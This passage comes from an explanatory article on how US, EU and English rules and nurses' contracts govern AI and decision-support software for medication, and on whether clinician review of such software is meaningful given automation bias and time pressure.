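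Professional bodies put most of the responsibility on the clinician. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its recommendations. The American Nurses Association holds nurses accountable for their practice even when a technology fails. Licensing boards may draw on such guidance, but it does not bind the courts. It also leaves open what a hospital owes the clinicians it holds responsible.

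Jurors may judge doctors differently for accepting an AI's advice than for rejecting it. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more leniently for accepting the advice. They were not similarly lenient toward doctors who rejected a recommendation of unusual care. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the experiment is weak evidence about verdicts. But it suggests that a doctor worried about lawsuits has a reason to accept the software's recommendation of a standard dose, even when the patient needs an unusual one.

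### When decision support counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the maker of a medical device to show that it is safe and effective. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support for clinicians is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
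- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The requirement for independent review bears most directly on oversight. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers explain in plain language which data the software uses, how they built it and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the clinician what is missing from the patient's record. In one example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device because the doctor can't see enough about the inputs, the test data or the variables that most influenced the advice.

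A language model that reviews drug charts could have the same problem. If it quotes a package insert, the pharmacist can check the fact about the drug, but can't tell from the quotation how the developer tested the model or whether it tends to fail with patients on 15 drugs.

The agency's examples cover several kinds of software that hospitals use for medication.

| Software | Is it a device? | Main reason |
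|---|---|---|
| Warning about a drug interaction or allergy | No, if the clinician can review its basis | It compares the order with drug labeling or published sources |
| Warning of low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug | No, on the same condition | It compares a test result with a preset range |
| Suggestion of one antibiotic from the patient's symptoms and history | Yes, but the FDA does not plan to enforce the device rules if no other choice is appropriate | It gives a specific treatment |
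| Sepsis alert | Yes | It gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision |
| Deterioration alert from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings | Yes | It analyzes a pattern for an urgent decision |

An alert about warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is therefore exempt if it explains the danger and the doctor can look up the source. Doctors must be able to review the basis for the alert, but nobody has to show that they do. At the health system where clinicians spent less than five seconds on the average alert, they had little time to do so. A hard stop is more difficult to classify, because exempt software must not replace or direct the clinician's judgment.

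A deterioration score that used only vital signs taken every few hours might avoid the FDA's restriction on software that analyzes patterns, since the agency generally does not count occasional measurements as a pattern. But if the alert requires an immediate response, it would still not qualify for exemption from device regulation, because the FDA assumes that the clinician won't have time to review its basis.

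The FDA has not defined how urgent a decision must be for the software supporting it to count as a device. In one of its examples, a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events is a device if it predicts them for the next 24 hours. Kaiser's model predicts deterioration within 12 hours, so it would clearly count as urgent by that standard.

The guidance is not binding, and a product that fits the definition of a device does not automatically come off the market. A hospital still has to ask whether the FDA has reviewed the version it is buying, and for what use.

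### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision-support software on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. Law firms have described the changes in quite different ways.

Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to avoid device regulation. The law firm Cooley concludes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that software with a single recommendation can now be exempt. Another firm, Covington, thinks the FDA has kept its interpretation of the law and has only decided not to enforce the rules when one option is clinically appropriate.

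The text supports Covington's reading. Software that gives one specific treatment still fails the requirement to offer recommendations, and the FDA describes its leniency as "enforcement discretion," which it could withdraw without a new law. The agency has not explained how a developer should establish that, for instance, only one antibiotic is appropriate.

The firms differ more sharply about urgent decisions and automation bias. The FDA no longer discusses either when it explains what counts as a recommendation, but it now considers both when it asks whether a clinician can review the advice independently, and a sepsis alert is still a device. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* instead reports that the FDA removed its discussion of both, which would let more software escape regulation.

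Some of the confusion came from the FDA's drafting. The January 6 version still mentioned urgency in at least one place under the old heading, as an article in the National Law Review pointed out. The FDA deleted such references on two pages of the January 29 version.

The FDA argues that people over-rely on software more in an emergency because they have no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the agency cites only one paper on automation bias, from 2004. Later experiments support the FDA's concern about over-reliance, but they also suggest that the agency gives urgency too much weight, since the medical students in Australia over-relied on drug alerts with no time limit.

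A doctor can independently review the basis for a warning, but when the software misses a dangerous order, there is no warning to review. Better explanations can't solve this problem. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes this kind of omission error, yet interaction checks, which can cause it every day, are exempt.

### Hospitals lose the model cards

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic record systems. According to ONC's parent department, HHS (2023), certified products supported care at more than 96% of hospitals. In 2023 ONC adopted a rule, HTI-1, that required developers of certified software to disclose how their predictive tools worked. The department wanted users to have the same basic information about every tool.

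From January 2025, each predictive tool, such as a sepsis or deterioration score, needed a "model card" with 31 items. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among these items the developer, the source of funding, the intended use, uses outside the tool's scope and descriptions of the training data. Developers also had to report how well the tool performed and how they would monitor it.

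ONC has now abolished the model card requirements. Its proposed *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* rule, known as HTI-5, would have removed them along with 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 26, 2026, removes only 14 criteria, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the model card requirements still end on December 28, 2026, together with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

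ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of complying discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, so that figure does not show what the cards cost.

Most public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the people who choose a hospital's software and monitor its safety. This is a good answer to ONC's point about clinicians. A description of training data doesn't help a nurse whose patient is deteriorating, but it does help a committee choose between deterioration scores, some of which catch far more deteriorations than others.

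ONC's appeal to other regulators is also only partly convincing. The FDA does not review exempt software, and the discrimination rule does not address whether a score is accurate overall. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to interpret the answers.

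### Europe and England

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. An interaction alert that is exempt from medical device regulation in the United States can therefore be regulated in the EU.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI-based medical devices that an outside body must assess. A model that predicts when patients will deteriorate would usually fall into this group. A plain table of drug interactions probably would not, because the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

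Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable these people to stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The hospital's duty seems more useful than the duty about awareness, because flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training. A pharmacist with the authority to suspend a faulty tool can at least act on what they notice.

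*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In England, two NHS safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, cover health software whether or not it uses AI. The developer and the NHS organization that installs the software must each keep a record of its hazards and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees that work. The officer is responsible for the safety of the system as a whole, but the role does not include approving individual orders.

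### What nurses have won, and what they lack

On October 26, 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI. In *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, Goldstein (2026) reports that the union, SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania, represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners there. The contract runs until October 13, 2029.

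According to Goldstein, the AI agreement is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. Protecting staffing ratios could also improve medication safety. If a hospital installs breathing monitors and then gives each nurse more patients, nobody may be free to check a patient on morphine when the alarm sounds.

How far the agreement protects clinical judgment depends on what happens after a nurse disagrees with the software. A nurse who can decline its advice but must then justify doing so to a manager, with six other patients waiting, will often follow it. Stronger protection would let the nurse hold the dose, require a doctor to respond within a set time and forbid discipline for a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse whose supervisor told him to follow the sepsis protocol, needed that kind of protection.

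The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, argues that many nurses lack even basic guidance. For *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) held focus groups with nurses and inventoried the AI tools they encounter at work. They conclude that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for an error.

The report opens with a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of several real ones, who uses at least eight kinds of AI in a night shift and looks for mistakes in AI-generated orders. Wells and Park then examine a scheduling program, a patient monitor and Epic's charting tools. Focus groups are good for discovering problems with such tools but cannot show how common the problems are. None of the three tools is mainly a medication checker, but the finding about responsibility still matters for drug treatment,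 because a nurse who doesn't know whether they may reject a calculated insulin dose can lose time finding out.

State law already lets nurses object in some cases. Texas requires nurses to seek clarification of an order they have reason to believe is inaccurate or harmful. They can also invoke "safe harbor" before carrying out an assignment they believe would violate their duty to the patient. This protects their license and job while a committee of peers reviews the matter. Both rules would apply if the order began as a software suggestion, although neither was written for AI.

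A newer Texas law, in force since September 2025, allows clinicians to use AI for recommendations on diagnosis and treatment if they review the records the AI creates, but it does not ensure that they have time to do so.

### The case for flexibility

Hospitals and developers have good reasons to resist detailed rules. Software changes quickly, and nobody negotiating a contract in 2026 can foresee every tool that will arrive before the contract expires in 2029. If each change needed a union's agreement, a hospital might also be slower to remove bad alerts. The team in Atlanta reduced nurses' alerts within six months, partly because it could quickly try new versions on the wards.

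An unlimited right to override the software would also be dangerous. Some overrides by nurses are mistakes, like the repeated morphine dose in Pennsylvania. Hospitals need to be able to require certain checks and to ask why a nurse skipped one.

Developers point out that badly designed rules can make software worse. Covington describes how the FDA's old position seemed to require a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate, so a doctor would have had to read alternatives that no one recommended. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make record systems, expects several HTI-5 changes to help both developers and the clinicians who use their products.

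National disclosures also cannot replace local testing. A deterioration score that performed well on one health system's patients may perform badly on another's, and a hospital can learn more about its own wards by running the score for a month without showing it to clinicians than by reading a model card. This argument is persuasive for hospitals with the staff to run such a test. For the others, removing the disclosures takes away information without replacing it.

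### Whether a named human is enough

Regulators, vendors and hospitals often answer worries about software by saying that a clinician makes the final decision. Clinician review has real value because a person can notice what the record leaves out. The experienced doctors in the London simulation also said they would stop most of the unsafe doses, although they were under no time pressure.

The plans of the Singapore health system NUHS show how much the available time can change. Its pharmacists spend about 850 hours a week on the tasks that its new AI tools are meant to take over, and the hospitals handle about 6,600 orders a day. If all those hours went to checking orders, each order would get about 66 seconds:

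(850 × 3,600 seconds) ÷ (6,600 × 7 orders) ≈ 66 seconds

If the tools saved 80% of that time and a pharmacist still had to approve every order, each order would get about 13 seconds. That is enough time to click "approve" but not to read the notes, check the kidney results and consider whether a drug is missing. The hospital's policy would still name the pharmacist as the decision-maker. It would be more honest to let the software approve low-risk orders openly and give pharmacists at least a minute for each of the rest.

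More time does not help a pharmacist if the screen shows only the wrong weight for the patient, and a nurse who finds the mistake still needs to be able to reach a doctor.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan reached a similar conclusion about government in 2022, after examining 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms. Green found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. Green wants institutions to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

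The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly control. The nurse in the Vanderbilt case only partly fits this description, because she failed to read a label. But her conviction did not change the cabinet's two-letter search.

Review by a person can still be substantial. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI companies screen requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. They therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not, so they were clearly not just agreeing with the software. However, these reviewers were judging payment requests, not treating patients, and the figures do not show whether the reversals were right.

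Hospitals could keep the same kind of count for medication and record how much time each reviewer had. If pharmacists reverse almost none of a tool's recommendations, someone should test the pharmacists in a simulation that includes a few deliberately wrong recommendations. If a hospital names a pharmacist as the final decision-maker, it should also name the manager who decides how many orders that pharmacist has to approve in an hour.
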